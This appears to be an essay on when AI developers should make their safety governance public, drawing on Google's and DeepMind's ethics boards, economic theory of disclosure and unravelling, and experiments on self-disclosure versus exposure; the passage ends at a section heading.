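# When AI developers should open their safety governance to public scrutiny

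## The choice of when to disclose, and the example of Google's ethics boards

Companies that develop advanced AI must repeatedly decide whether a system is safe enough to train, use or release. Safety governance means the bodies, rules and procedures by which a company makes those decisions, along with whoever checks them. It can include an ethics board, a committee that can stop a launch, a rule about which tests must come first, or a contract with an outside auditor. Many developers now publish a safety framework, which sets danger thresholds, the tests for them and the steps the company will take when a model crosses one, but much of the rest of their safety governance is not public.

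Developers also choose when to tell outsiders about their safety governance. A company can announce a new board when it appoints the members, or withhold the details for a while. One reason to wait is that AI is controversial, and the company might expect a fairer hearing once the argument has died down. But people may notice the silence and draw their own conclusions. Whether waiting reduces public distrust or adds to it is mostly a factual question, and much of the evidence comes from older disputes over genetically modified food, vaccines and driverless cars. AI has its own long-running case in Google's ethics boards, which began with the sale of a company.

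### DeepMind's board, 2014 to 2017

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company whose founders included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The public learned from a leak that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. On 26 January The Information, a technology news site, cited two people familiar with the deal in reporting that the board was meant to make sure nobody abused DeepMind's technology. The next day a Google spokeswoman confirmed the purchase to the news agency AFP but declined to comment on anything else, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014).

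Within ten days of the news that Google was buying DeepMind, the ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) discussed possible explanations in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*. Google had bought seven robotics companies in a single month, one of which held contracts with the US military, and they asked whether it was building a robot army or something like Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. They allowed that the DeepMind purchase might only be about better search results, and they blamed the gossip on an "information-vacuum". But they also asked "What exactly is DeepMind so worried about", given that it had insisted on a board. Because nobody would describe the board, a safeguard had started to look like evidence of a danger. These are two commentators speculating, which tells us little about what the wider public believed.

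9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* quotes a profile in MIT Technology Review from later that year, in which Hassabis confirmed that he was creating the board. He laughed that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, and said it was on the first rungs of the ladder.

The fullest set of questions came in June 2015, when Amir Mizroch of the Wall Street Journal reported on a talk with Suleyman, in an article reposted as Madan's *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*. Mizroch reported that DeepMind had made the board a condition of the sale, and that the terms also barred Google from using DeepMind's AI work for military or intelligence purposes. Academics and journalists had repeatedly asked for more information. Suleyman would not tell Mizroch who sat on the board, how Google chose them, how the board would work or what powers it would have.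 "We will make it public in due course," he said. He said Google was assembling academics, policy researchers, economists, philosophers and lawyers to work on ethics, but that only three or four people were focused on it so far. A Google spokeswoman declined to comment.

Mizroch also asked why the membership was secret. Suleyman replied that he completely agreed with the point and had put it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, himself. He added, "Fundamentally we remain a corporation." He seems to have pressed for openness without success, though he did not say so.

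Nobody at Google said the company was waiting for public alarm about AI to pass, although the circumstances could suggest it. In the same conversation, Suleyman complained that killer robots and mad scientists had taken over the public discussion of AI, and he called existential risk (the idea that AI might wipe out humanity) a distraction from nearer ethical problems. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all voiced alarm in the preceding year. But the only reason Suleyman gave for the delay was that Google is a corporation, which explains very little. Google delayed disclosure during a controversy without giving a date or a real explanation, and it never announced a policy of waiting for calm, so the case does not test one.

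Nature World News reported in December 2016 that Suleyman had said he wanted to publish the names but still had not done so. The article mixes up his 2015 answers with later ones, so it is of little use beyond that fact.

In October 2017, DeepMind publicly launched a second ethics group. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, introduced a research unit that would study the effects of AI on society, promised transparency and invited comments on its principles. They did not mention the older board. Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* described a group that had been 18 months in the making, with up to 25 staff and six unpaid outside fellows. The new unit would publish all its research. But press coverage kept returning to the older board. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* pointed out in its headline that one of them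 was still secret, and observed that the new one showed no sign of examining DeepMind's own work. By then, Suleyman had told Wired UK that the older board dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, which he put 10 to 30 years away.

Nearly four years after the sale, outsiders knew that the board existed, why it had been set up and roughly what it was supposed to consider, but not who was on it or whether it could stop anything.

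At the same time, DeepMind was running a very open oversight body. Its health division had obtained the records of 1.5 million patients through a partnership with a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), and a 2016 New Scientist investigation made that access notorious. DeepMind had invited nine outside reviewers to oversee the division. Daly (2018), in *Responsible AI Needs Radical Transparency*, reported that their terms were no confidentiality agreement, a budget of their own and a published report every year. The reviewers hired a law firm to review the data-sharing contracts, and DeepMind let them read the passages it had redacted for everyone else. They found some minor vulnerabilities and told the company that it was doing too little to engage the public.

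Even so, Quartz initially suggested in its 2017 article that it was unclear how DeepMind's NHS work got any ethical review. It later removed the sentence and added a note about the nine reviewers. One reporter's mistake is weak evidence, but it suggests that a secret body can affect what people assume about an open one alongside it.

The open panel did not last either. Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* quotes the opening of a 2019 Wall Street Journal report that Google was disbanding it amid arguments over its effectiveness. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes the opening of a 2021 story in the same newspaper, which reported that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure and that Google had called off the talks. Nobody had reported the end of the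 talks before, and the information again came from people familiar with the matter.

### Two councils that Google announced

Google was open about at least one of its advisory bodies, a council it set up under considerable pressure four months after the DeepMind deal.

In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people could ask a search engine to remove results that appear when someone searches for their name. The press called this the "right to be forgotten". Google said it now had to weigh each person's claim against the public's right to information, case by case, and wanted expert advice on how to do so. Price (2015), in *Google's Advisory Committee Says No to Global Right to be Forgotten*, reported that Google's advisory council had eight members, including academics and the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales, who were paid only expenses and signed no contracts or non-disclosure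 agreements. The council met in Madrid, Rome, Paris, Warsaw, Berlin, London and finally Brussels. It accepted comments from anyone and put videos of the meetings online. By the Brussels meeting, LSE noted, Google had received more than 160,000 requests and had removed 41.8% of the links it had evaluated.

The public knew much more about Google's advisory council on the right to be forgotten than about the DeepMind board, but the council still drew complaints. Santa Clara University's *Revisiting the Right to Be Forgotten* recorded that critics objected to Google picking the members and screening the speakers. Two senior Google executives, Eric Schmidt and David Drummond, led the council. Its February 2015 report backed Google's decision to apply the right-to-be-forgotten ruling only inside the EU, which regulators had challenged. SCL's *Google Advisory Council Reports on RtbF* (2015) stressed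 that the report had no legal standing.

The more serious gap was that the council did not examine how Google had decided any of its tens of thousands of removal cases, as The Conversation's *Google's lip service to privacy* complained. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher on the council, had recommended such an examination with the Cambridge researcher Julia Powles. Without it, an outsider could watch every hearing and still not know whether Google was making the decisions well.

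Although this council and the DeepMind board date from the same year at the same company, they differ in too many other ways to serve as a natural experiment. A court had already made the removals a public matter, and Google had to act on them at once, whereas the DeepMind board was about systems that might not exist for decades. The comparison shows only that Google was able to name the members of an advisory body during a heated public argument, take criticism for its choices, and still see the body finish its report.

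In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for drone technology, and the company withdrew from the work and published a set of AI principles. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), published on 26 March 2019, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which would consider hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition. The hope, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), was that the council would help Google handle such questions without press scandals, employee protests or legal trouble.

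Walker named all eight members, and Google (2019) published long biographies of them. Floridi was a member again, alongside the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, were also members. The council was due to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

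James's appointment caused an immediate uproar. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reported that more than 2,300 people signed an open letter that described her views as "anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant" and demanded her removal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from Vox, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, adds that thousands of Google employees had signed the petition against James, and that Gibbens's drone business also drew objections. Acquisti resigned. Bryson said publicly that she knew worse about another member. On 4 April Google told Vox that it was closing the council, which had lasted barely more than a week (Piper, 2019). Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

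Google lost the council within nine days of announcing the names, and people who favour discretion will see this as their best example. But the signatories objected to whom Google had chosen, and a later announcement would not have changed that. Had Google kept the list quiet for a year, critics could also have accused it of concealment, though a year of sensible advice might have made the council easier to defend. Nobody can say which effect would have been stronger. The case also does not show what would have happened if Google had asked for views on a draft list, because Walker presented the appointments as settled.

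Naming members does not usually end a board within days, either. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier discuss the ethics board of Axon, the company that makes Tasers. It ran for three years, then failed because Axon could bypass it. Nine of its eleven members resigned because the company had announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

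### What there is to disclose, and when

"Going public" can mean disclosing any of five things about a company's safety governance: that a body or rule exists, who sits on it, what powers it has, what it decides, and the evidence behind the decisions. Google disclosed ATEAC's members before there was anything else to disclose. It was open about the 2014 council's hearings but not about the removals they concerned.

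The design questions that Schuett and colleagues set out for an ethics board overlap with these. They cover the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources, how it makes decisions, and whether those decisions bind the company. A company could publish all of this on the board's first day, but decisions and evidence build up only once the board is at work.

| Body | Existence | Members | Powers | Decisions | Evidence |
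|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board (2014) | Leak, then confirmation by Hassabis | Secret as of October 2017 | Suleyman declined to describe them in 2015 | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| "Right to be forgotten" council (2014) | Public from the start | Public | Advisory only | Report in February 2015 | Open hearings, but no review of Google's actual removals |
| DeepMind Health reviewers (2016) | Public | Public | Free to investigate and to speak out | Annual reports | Reviewers saw the blacked-out contract passages; the public saw their findings |
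| ATEAC (2019) | Public at launch | Public at launch | Advisory | None before Google closed it | None |

The rows are uneven, and the left-hand columns are much easier to fill. A company can publish a list of distinguished names without giving anyone a way to check its conduct. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for the similar case of ethics principles that serve mainly as public relations. To judge whether a board makes any difference, outsiders need to see its powers, its decisions and the evidence, which are also what a company has most reason to guard.

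A company can disclose each of the five at one of four times:

- before the arrangement takes effect, while outsiders can still influence it
- at launch
- after a delay that the company chooses
- only on exposure, when a leak, journalist, regulator or critic has already told the public

Disclosure is early here if the company tells people before an arrangement takes effect or before outsiders raise the matter, and late if it tells them after a delay of its choosing or once outsiders have raised it. A company can disclose some facts about a body early and others late or not at all. Google published the names of the 2014 council's members at the outset but never published a proper account of the council's removal decisions. The DeepMind board's existence became public through exposure, and its membership was still undisclosed in October 2017.

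None of Google's cases is a clear example of disclosing a decision before it takes effect. Walker announced ATEAC some days before its first scheduled meeting, but the choices people objected to were already in effect.

### Trust and acceptance

It also matters whether a company times its disclosure to gain trust or acceptance, both of which are called public confidence. Trust is the belief that an organisation is honest, competent and mindful of other people's interests. Acceptance is the willingness to use a technology or let it go ahead. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Many people use a search engine every day without thinking its owner honest, and someone who trusts an engineer's warning about a bridge may refuse to drive over it.

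News about safety governance can improve people's opinion of a company while worsening their opinion of the technology. The 9to5Google writer who reported Hassabis's confirmation found it "chilling" that such clever people feared what AI might do, but slightly reassuring that Google was thinking seriously about the problem. This is one blogger's reaction, and his alarm was much stronger than his reassurance.

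Studies need to measure trust in a developer separately from acceptance of its product, because disclosure can affect them differently. Suppose a developer publishes the minutes of a board that nearly blocked a release. Readers might trust the company more for its candour but be less willing to use the product. The disclosure would then look like a success in a survey that asked only about trust, and like a failure in one that asked only about willingness to use the product. Neither survey would show whether the company deserved the trust, which depends on how good the board is.

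Nobody measured either quantity in the Google cases. The evidence is headlines, a petition and some resignations, which come from the people who cared most. Someone who signs a letter against one board member is judging Google's choice of adviser, and the signature may not be evidence of what they think of AI.

### The argument for waiting, and the argument against

Someone defending delay could argue that the public needs a safeguard that works more than it needs a prompt announcement, and that publicity at the wrong moment can wreck the safeguard. Within days of the leak, the DeepMind board had become a reason to fear robot armies, before anyone outside knew what it did. In that climate, further details may only feed the same fears, and first impressions may last after the fears have faded.

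Rules in their early stages are also difficult to disclose. Google may not have had much of a system to describe in mid-2015, when three or four people were working on the question. If it had published a charter then, readers would have taken a rough plan for a commitment, and any later change might have looked like backsliding. Staff might also have stopped proposing changes for fear of giving that impression.

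Publicity can also harm board members' own reputations. ATEAC's members became targets of criticism before they had given any advice, and future candidates might decline to serve after seeing the coverage. A board limited to people who don't mind a public fight may not be the best one. Google's remark about the current environment comes closest to this argument, but Google was explaining why it had closed a public council and did not link the remark to its private one.

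A company with unfinished rules can publish them as a draft and ask for comments, much as DeepMind did with the principles of its 2017 research unit. The members of the 2014 council faced criticism and still finished their work. Fear of attacks is a reason to withhold members' names, and unfinished rules are a reason to withhold a charter, but neither is much of a reason to hide a board's existence or purpose. A company may never want to release some material, such as research that could help somebody build a biological weapon, but that is because the material is dangerous, whether or not the company is facing public controversy.

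The main objection to waiting is that people form judgements while a company says nothing. Lin and Selinger responded to the silence with speculation in 2014, and in 2017 the headline was about the secrecy itself. When he spoke to Daly, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament and one of DeepMind Health's reviewers, asked of any company that will not open itself to an inquiry that might find problems, "what is it trying to hide?" Huppert had a stake in this, since he was defending the model of review he worked under, but the question is natural, and a company that has chosen silence is badly placed to answer it.

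The board's existence leaked through unnamed sources, and so did the failed talks over DeepMind's independence seven years later. In both cases journalists chose the timing and the framing. But a company can sometimes keep this kind of secret. The names of the board's members stayed out of the press for more than three years, despite steady requests from people whose job is to find such things out. A company that has kept such a secret will not be much swayed by warnings that everything leaks.

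Three or four episodes at one firm are too few to establish how much suspicion silence causes, how much worse exposure is than an announcement, or whether a controversy cools while a company waits. They do show that waiting is difficult in practice, because somebody has to decide when to stop. A company that only means to postpone disclosure can say so, give its reason and set a date. The phrase "in due course" did not commit Google to anything, and an outsider in 2015 could not tell whether the company was postponing disclosure or refusing it.

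## What people infer when a company says nothing

Outsiders still had to decide what to make of Google's silence. In the early 1980s, economists studied a commercial version of this problem, in which a seller can reveal a product's quality but doesn't. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both concluded that the buyer should assume the worst. Sellers who expect this will reveal everything, except perhaps those with the worst to hide. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI developers, keeping safety governance quiet until a controversy cooled would be pointless, because the public would already rank the silent company last.

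### The argument step by step

Suppose an inspector has rated the safety governance of five companies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. Each company can publish its rating or say nothing, but it can't lie. Each wants the public to think as well of it as possible.

If five companies are rated 1 to 5, one at each rating, and the public reads nothing into silence, it gives every silent company the average rating, 3. The companies rated 4 and 5 then do better by publishing. The average of the other three is 2, and once the public works this out, the company rated 3 also does better by publishing. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the company rated 2 publishes as well. Only the company rated 1 is still silent, and the public can infer its rating from its silence.

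These rounds don't have to happen in real time, because companies and the public can work out the end point in advance. Milgrom proved the result more directly. A seller can always disclose everything, so no seller will stay silent if the truth would earn a higher opinion. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average about the silent sellers, so if they overrated some, they would underrate others, and those sellers would disclose. In the only stable outcome, buyers rate every seller correctly.

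Grossman showed that unravelling happens even when the seller is a monopolist. In his example, a box can hold anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six on the label, a buyer should conclude that there are six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. By this reasoning, readers should take a company's vague statement to mean the least it could. If a developer says only that a board "advises" on launches, readers should assume the board can't stop one.

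The argument needs several things to be true:

- Buyers can check the claims. Grossman's examples were the number of oranges in a box and the weight of a diamond, as opposed to a doctor's boast of being the best in the world.
- Disclosing costs next to nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information. Milgrom went further and noted that he had in effect let buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
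- Buyers follow the reasoning to the end, and sellers expect them to.

Later theorists worked out what happens when some of these conditions fail. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces two of the exceptions to papers from the 1980s: sellers below some threshold keep quiet if disclosure is costly, and an informed seller can keep quiet and appear uninformed if buyers aren't sure that the seller knows anything. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) adds that the result breaks down when buyers can only partly verify the information.

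According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), though, a cost prevents unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing. If publishing cost each of the five companies the equivalent of a quarter of a rating point, the company rated 2 would still get 1.75, more than the 1.5 it would get by staying silent along with the company rated 1. A cost of more than a full point would keep it silent.

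Doubt about whether a company has a rating does more to prevent unravelling. Suppose there are five more companies that no inspector has visited, and that their ratings would also average 3. The public can't tell them from companies that are hiding a rating. If the companies rated 1 and 2 stay silent, the seven silent companies average 18/7, or about 2.6. The company rated 2 is then better off staying silent and the company rated 3 is better off publishing, so the unravelling stops there.

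### The experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people reason this way under favourable laboratory conditions. At Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played a guessing game for 45 rounds. A computer put the players into new anonymous pairs each round, which made it hard to build a reputation. It drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or skip. The other player, the receiver, saw the number or a blank and then guessed the number in steps of a half. The instructions made clear that a blank meant the sender had chosen not to report.

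Both players earned laboratory money according to the guess:

- Receiver: 110 − 20 × |secret number − guess|^1.4
- Sender: 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4

Receivers earned the most by guessing correctly, while senders earned the most when the guess was high, whatever the truth. A guess of 2 earned the sender about 17 units, a guess of 2.5 about 38 and a guess of 3 about 57. The players saw the payoffs in a table, so they didn't need to calculate them.

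If the theory were right, every sender with a 2 or higher would report it, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank. Jin and colleagues found that most senders with high numbers did report them, including over 90% of those with a 4 or 5 and over 80% of those with a 3. But only 44.5% of senders with a 2 and 11.0% of those with a 1 reported theirs.

Receivers judged senders who disclosed nothing too favorably. The three groups differed in whether players kept the same role throughout and whether they learned the outcome after each round.

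| Group | People | Average guess at a blank | Average true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 114 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 120 | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 90 | 1.90 | 1.68 |

Because receivers guessed about 2.25 when they saw a blank, a sender with a 1 or a 2 earned more by withholding it, while a sender with a 3 earned more by reporting it. The senders seemed to understand this. After the last round, senders in the two groups without feedback put the average guess at 2.27 and 2.14, close to the true figures. The receivers were less accurate about the senders. In the same two groups, they thought about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when about 42% had. They therefore overestimated how many of the blanks were middling numbers.

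Even so, silence counted against the sender. A player who read nothing into a blank would have guessed about 3, but the average guess in every group was well below that. Only senders with a 1 or a 2 gained by keeping quiet.

Feedback reduced the gain. After each round, players in the feedback group saw the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the guess and their own payoff. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high usually guessed lower the next time a sender reported nothing. Over the final 15 rounds, the average guess in this group was 1.50 and the average true number was 1.46, so the gain had almost disappeared. Senders in this group also reported more of their 2s, 50% compared with 42% or 43% in the other groups. In the group with fixed roles and no feedback, the gap between guesses and true numbers was as wide at the end as at the beginning.

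Two other remedies did not work. Jin and colleagues had some receivers guess again at ten times the usual pay, and they missed the best guess by about the same margin as before. Other players saw a summary of how often all the senders in their session had reported or withheld each number, which was enough to calculate the right guess exactly, but their guesses didn't fall. So people did better when they learned right away that a guess was wrong, but not when they saw the overall statistics.

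The averages also hide a split among receivers. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each one was, most fell near one of two extremes, either drawing roughly the right conclusion from a blank or treating it as meaningless.

### Repeats of the experiment, and evidence from real markets

Repeat experiments have also found over-generous guesses. When Jin and colleagues repeated their game with 212 people at New York University, guesses at a blank were 0.45 too high, compared with 0.48 in the matching group at Harvard. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, ran a similar game with 303 people in Nottingham, without feedback. One version let pairs of receivers discuss their guesses in an online chat, and another presented the number as a restaurant's hygiene rating, which the owner could display or not. Neither change made much difference. In all three versions,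 average guesses at a blank were between 2.19 and 2.26, while the true averages were between 1.82 and 1.96.

Montero and Sheth disagree with Jin and colleagues about the senders. In Nottingham, only 63% to 69% of senders with a 3 reported it, although reporting it would have earned them more. Some companies may therefore stay silent by mistake because they overestimate how favorably people will interpret their silence.

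The theory has also had some success in the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey had buyers bid against each other for items of hidden quality. The prices and quality of the items sold unseen both unravelled. Bidders in an auction have a strong reason to think hard about what a seller is hiding, and they get practice at it.

Field evidence mostly suggests that people don't fully infer bad news from silence. Many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until the law required it. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that film companies tend to withhold their worse films from critics until release, and that audiences don't fully allow for this. Filmgoers soon find out whether a film is bad, but they may never notice that critics hadn't seen it before release, so they learn little about what silence means. The film evidence is limited because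 films withheld from critics may differ from other films in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Lane and Zhou (2022), in *Failure of unravelling theory?*, avoided the problem by choosing at random which CVs left out the degree class. They sent 12,301 job applications from 22 fictional graduates to employers advertising on a British jobs site, varying whether the CV gave the class and what it was. British degree classes run from a first down to a third, and the theory implies that employers should treat a CV with no class like one with a third.

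| Degree class on the CV | Positive replies |
|---|---|
| First | 15.0% |
| Upper second | 13.1% |
| None given | 12.6% |
| Lower second | 11.3% |
| Third | 10.3% |

Applicants with a third-class degree did better when they left the class off their CVs, by a statistically significant margin. Lane and Zhou checked whether CV-filtering software could explain the result and concluded that it could not. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, since recruiters read CVs for a living. But they probably learn the missing class only for the few candidates who get far enough to show a certificate, so they may have a lot of practice with very little feedback.

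### How far this applies to safety governance

The first difficulty is that most claims about safety governance are much harder to verify than the weight of a diamond, which anyone with scales can check. Outsiders can ask the people named as board members whether they really serve, and can read the board's formal powers if the company publishes its charter. They can't easily tell whether managers will bypass the board, as Axon's did. If a badly run company can publish the same reassuring words as a well-run one, readers learn little from either the words or their absence. Outside reviewers with real access, like DeepMind Health's, can partly solve this problem.

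Silence is also informative only if people know there is something to disclose. Before the leak, outsiders had no reason to wonder about DeepMind's ethics board, so they inferred nothing from Google's silence about it. After the leak, Lin and Selinger speculated about robot armies. Players in the laboratory game couldn't speculate so freely, because everyone knew that the lowest number was 1. No one has defined the worst possible safety governance, so people who assume the worst about a company can imagine almost anything.

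If most leading developers publish a safety framework, or a system card (a report issued with a model on its abilities, risks and safety tests), readers can more easily notice a developer that doesn't. They also get a better idea of what good and bad arrangements look like. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) tested experimentally whether competition between senders increases unravelling, the process in which senders disclose because receivers treat silence as bad news. Without competition, unravelling remained incomplete.

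A company may also have decent reasons for silence, such as security concerns or rules that are still in draft. Google in mid-2015 may have resembled one of the companies that no inspector had visited. The more companies there are like this, the less anyone can conclude from silence, and the easier it is for an evasive company to hide among them. Setting a date for disclosure helps an honest company stand out, because anyone can check whether it kept to the date.

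Jin and colleagues mention a theory by Matthews and Postlewaite that sellers may choose not to test a product so that nobody can later demand the results. Likewise, an AI developer that never commissions an outside review has no bad review to disclose. Jin and colleagues also cite Grubb's argument that a firm may hold back even good news, because publishing it now would make a later silence harder to explain. A developer that publishes encouraging test results for one model will face questions if it publishes nothing for the next.

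Feedback is probably the most important difference between the game and real cases. In the years after the DeepMind sale, people who guessed about the board's powers couldn't find out whether they had been too generous. If the public behaves like the receivers who got no feedback, its guesses will remain somewhat too generous, and a developer with weak safety governance will gain by saying nothing, contrary to the claim that secrecy always backfires. Specialist journalists and regulators see more cases and may learn to be more suspicious, although none of these experiments tested them.

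A well governed developer has much less to gain from silence. Senders with a 3 or better lost money by not disclosing it, even when receivers guessed most generously. The developer with the most reason to wait is one whose arrangements are poor now but likely to improve. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that is waiting for the public to calm down.

### Can a guessing game explain political distrust?

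Students guessing numbers in a game are in a very different position from citizens judging Google. The students had no history with the sender and nothing to be angry about. A real company's reputation depends on its past conduct and on what people's friends and newspapers say about it. The game also measures only an estimate of quality, which is narrower than trust.

Parts of this objection are weak. Neither higher stakes nor a realistic story about restaurants changed the receivers' behaviour, and professional recruiters also gave silent applicants the benefit of the doubt. But none of these studies covers a company that its audience already dislikes. Such an audience may be less generous, because people who already expect the lowest score can't overestimate a company that stays silent.

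People might also resent concealment itself, apart from what they think it hides. Jin and colleagues found a slight hint of this. They asked 26 of the New York players to guess again at a number from an earlier round, this time against a computer, so that a low guess could no longer cost another person money. The average guess rose by about 0.2, which may mean that some players had earlier guessed low to punish senders. The change was not statistically significant and, with only 26 people, could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it could be much stronger in a political dispute, and it would also hurt a company with good safety governance.

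Jin and colleagues also left exposure out of the game. In the groups without feedback, nobody found out what a silent sender had been hiding, and senders moved on to a new partner each round. A company remains identifiable, and a journalist may publish the facts years later. The game therefore probably overstates how much silence benefits a company with something to hide. Experiments that compare exposure with self-disclosure, in which an organisation reveals its own bad news, are a better guide to the harm exposure does.

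## Announcing a problem yourself or being exposed

A company that keeps quiet about a problem may never be found out. But if a journalist, a regulator or a former employee reveals it, the company has to explain both the problem and its silence. For more than thirty years, researchers have compared this kind of exposure with self-disclosure, which they call "stealing thunder". Trial lawyers already knew that it is often better to mention a witness's criminal record before the other side does.

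### Why confessing might help

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) discusses two explanations for why it helps to announce a problem yourself. One is that a confession looks honest because the person had an obvious reason to say nothing. The other comes from commodity theory, which holds that people value information more when it seems scarce or secret. On that view, a problem seems more important when a reporter has to dig it up than when the company volunteers it, which makes it feel like old news. Exposure also keeps the story interesting because people wonder whether the company was hiding the problem, hadn't noticed it or meant to speak up later.

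If confession works by showing honesty, people should trust the company more but think the problem just as serious, whereas if it works by making the news seem old, they should think the problem is smaller. The second effect would be of mixed value at best for an AI developer, since a confession that makes a real danger look minor is not much use to the public.

The evidence for the honesty explanation is more consistent than the evidence for the severity explanation. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen's 2005 experiment, one of the first on company crises, found that people rated a company that broke its own bad news as more credible and thought the crisis less severe. In *Weathering the crisis*, Lee (2016) found no change in perceived severity. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, traced the benefit to perceived trustworthiness. By contrast, *How to tell the crisis* (2025), which studied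 companies that report their own legal violations, found that the effect worked through perceived severity and then anger, and that it depended on the company's record of social responsibility.

### What the experiments found

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues ran six experiments. In the main one, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about an invented politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. In every version he gave the money back. Some students learned of the donation from an oversight committee, others from the politician himself. In some versions he also explained why he was coming forward (he didn't want to break the public's trust, and dishonesty is unjust), how his team had found the donation, or both. The students then rated him from 1 to 9.

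| Who broke the news | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight committee | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Politician, bare admission | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| Politician, saying why he confessed | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Politician, saying how he found out | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| Politician, saying both | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

The bare admission raised trustworthiness by about one point, and adding either explanation raised it by nearly another point. The bare admission's effect on credibility could easily be chance. Giving both explanations did no better than giving one, so the students weren't just rewarding a longer message.

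The other five experiments were less impressive individually, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues deserve credit for including them. Two concerned a doctor whose patient suffered after he neglected post-surgery checks, and one used Spanish students. Across all 1,573 students, the bare admission earned higher ratings than exposure for trustworthiness, expertise and credibility, but the correlations were small (.13, .08 and .09 respectively). A correlation of .13 means that who broke the news accounts for about 2% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings. Many students who read the confession trusted the man less than the typical student who read the exposure did.

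Adding an explanation raised trustworthiness and credibility further, but not expertise. The paper also gives .13 as the size of the explanations' effect on trustworthiness, but this looks like an error, because the test statistic is half as large as for the bare admission. The true figure is probably about .07.

It made no detectable difference whether the politician or doctor had done anything to put things right, which should worry anyone who hopes that confession and good conduct go together. The explanations were also all flattering. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues point out that a confession would look much worse if the real reason was that an employee had threatened to go public.

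It is less clear which companies benefit. Over three experiments, Fennis and Stroebe found that self-disclosure improved people's choices as consumers, their trust in the company and their opinion of it only if the company had a poor reputation to begin with. If people already thought well of the company, it made no difference who disclosed the problem. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that well regarded companies that confessed ended up with more trust than badly regarded ones that did. The two findings are compatible, because the well regarded companies could have started with more trust and gained none by confessing.

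The Dutch studies do disagree about which kind of crisis self-disclosure helps in. In the experiment with 273 people, self-disclosure worked better than exposure when a product had caused harm. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018) tested 180 people and found no advantage when a product had caused harm, but a clear one when the company had acted immorally. The experiments had only about 34 and 45 people per version, so I would not rely much on either pattern.

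More important for AI developers, Lee also found that the benefit of self-disclosure disappeared when people noticed that the company was trying to persuade them. The politician in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' study gained by announcing his moral motives, but a more suspicious audience could take the same words as a sales pitch, and many people already read AI companies' announcements that way. Lee also found that people who were attached to the brand responded more favorably to self-disclosure, which is in some tension with Fennis and Stroebe's finding about poor reputations.

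Researchers have complained about inconsistent findings in this field before. Kotowski wrote a thesis at Michigan State University to reconcile them. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* paired six real crises involving self-disclosure with six involving exposure, in Western and non-Western settings, and concluded that disclosing a problem yourself may not work the same way everywhere.

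Most of the experiments asked students to rate an invented case once, usually straight after reading it. The participants had no history with the company and read no later coverage of it, so the experiments can't show whether a company that confesses is better off a year later. They also concern definite wrongdoing, such as an illegal donation. A developer that hasn't named the members of its safety board has not obviously done anything wrong, and people may not see it as confessing when it eventually names them.

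The experiments also leave out the outcome a secretive company hopes for, in which the problem never becomes public. They compare bad news announced by the company with the same news revealed by someone else.

### When waiting pays

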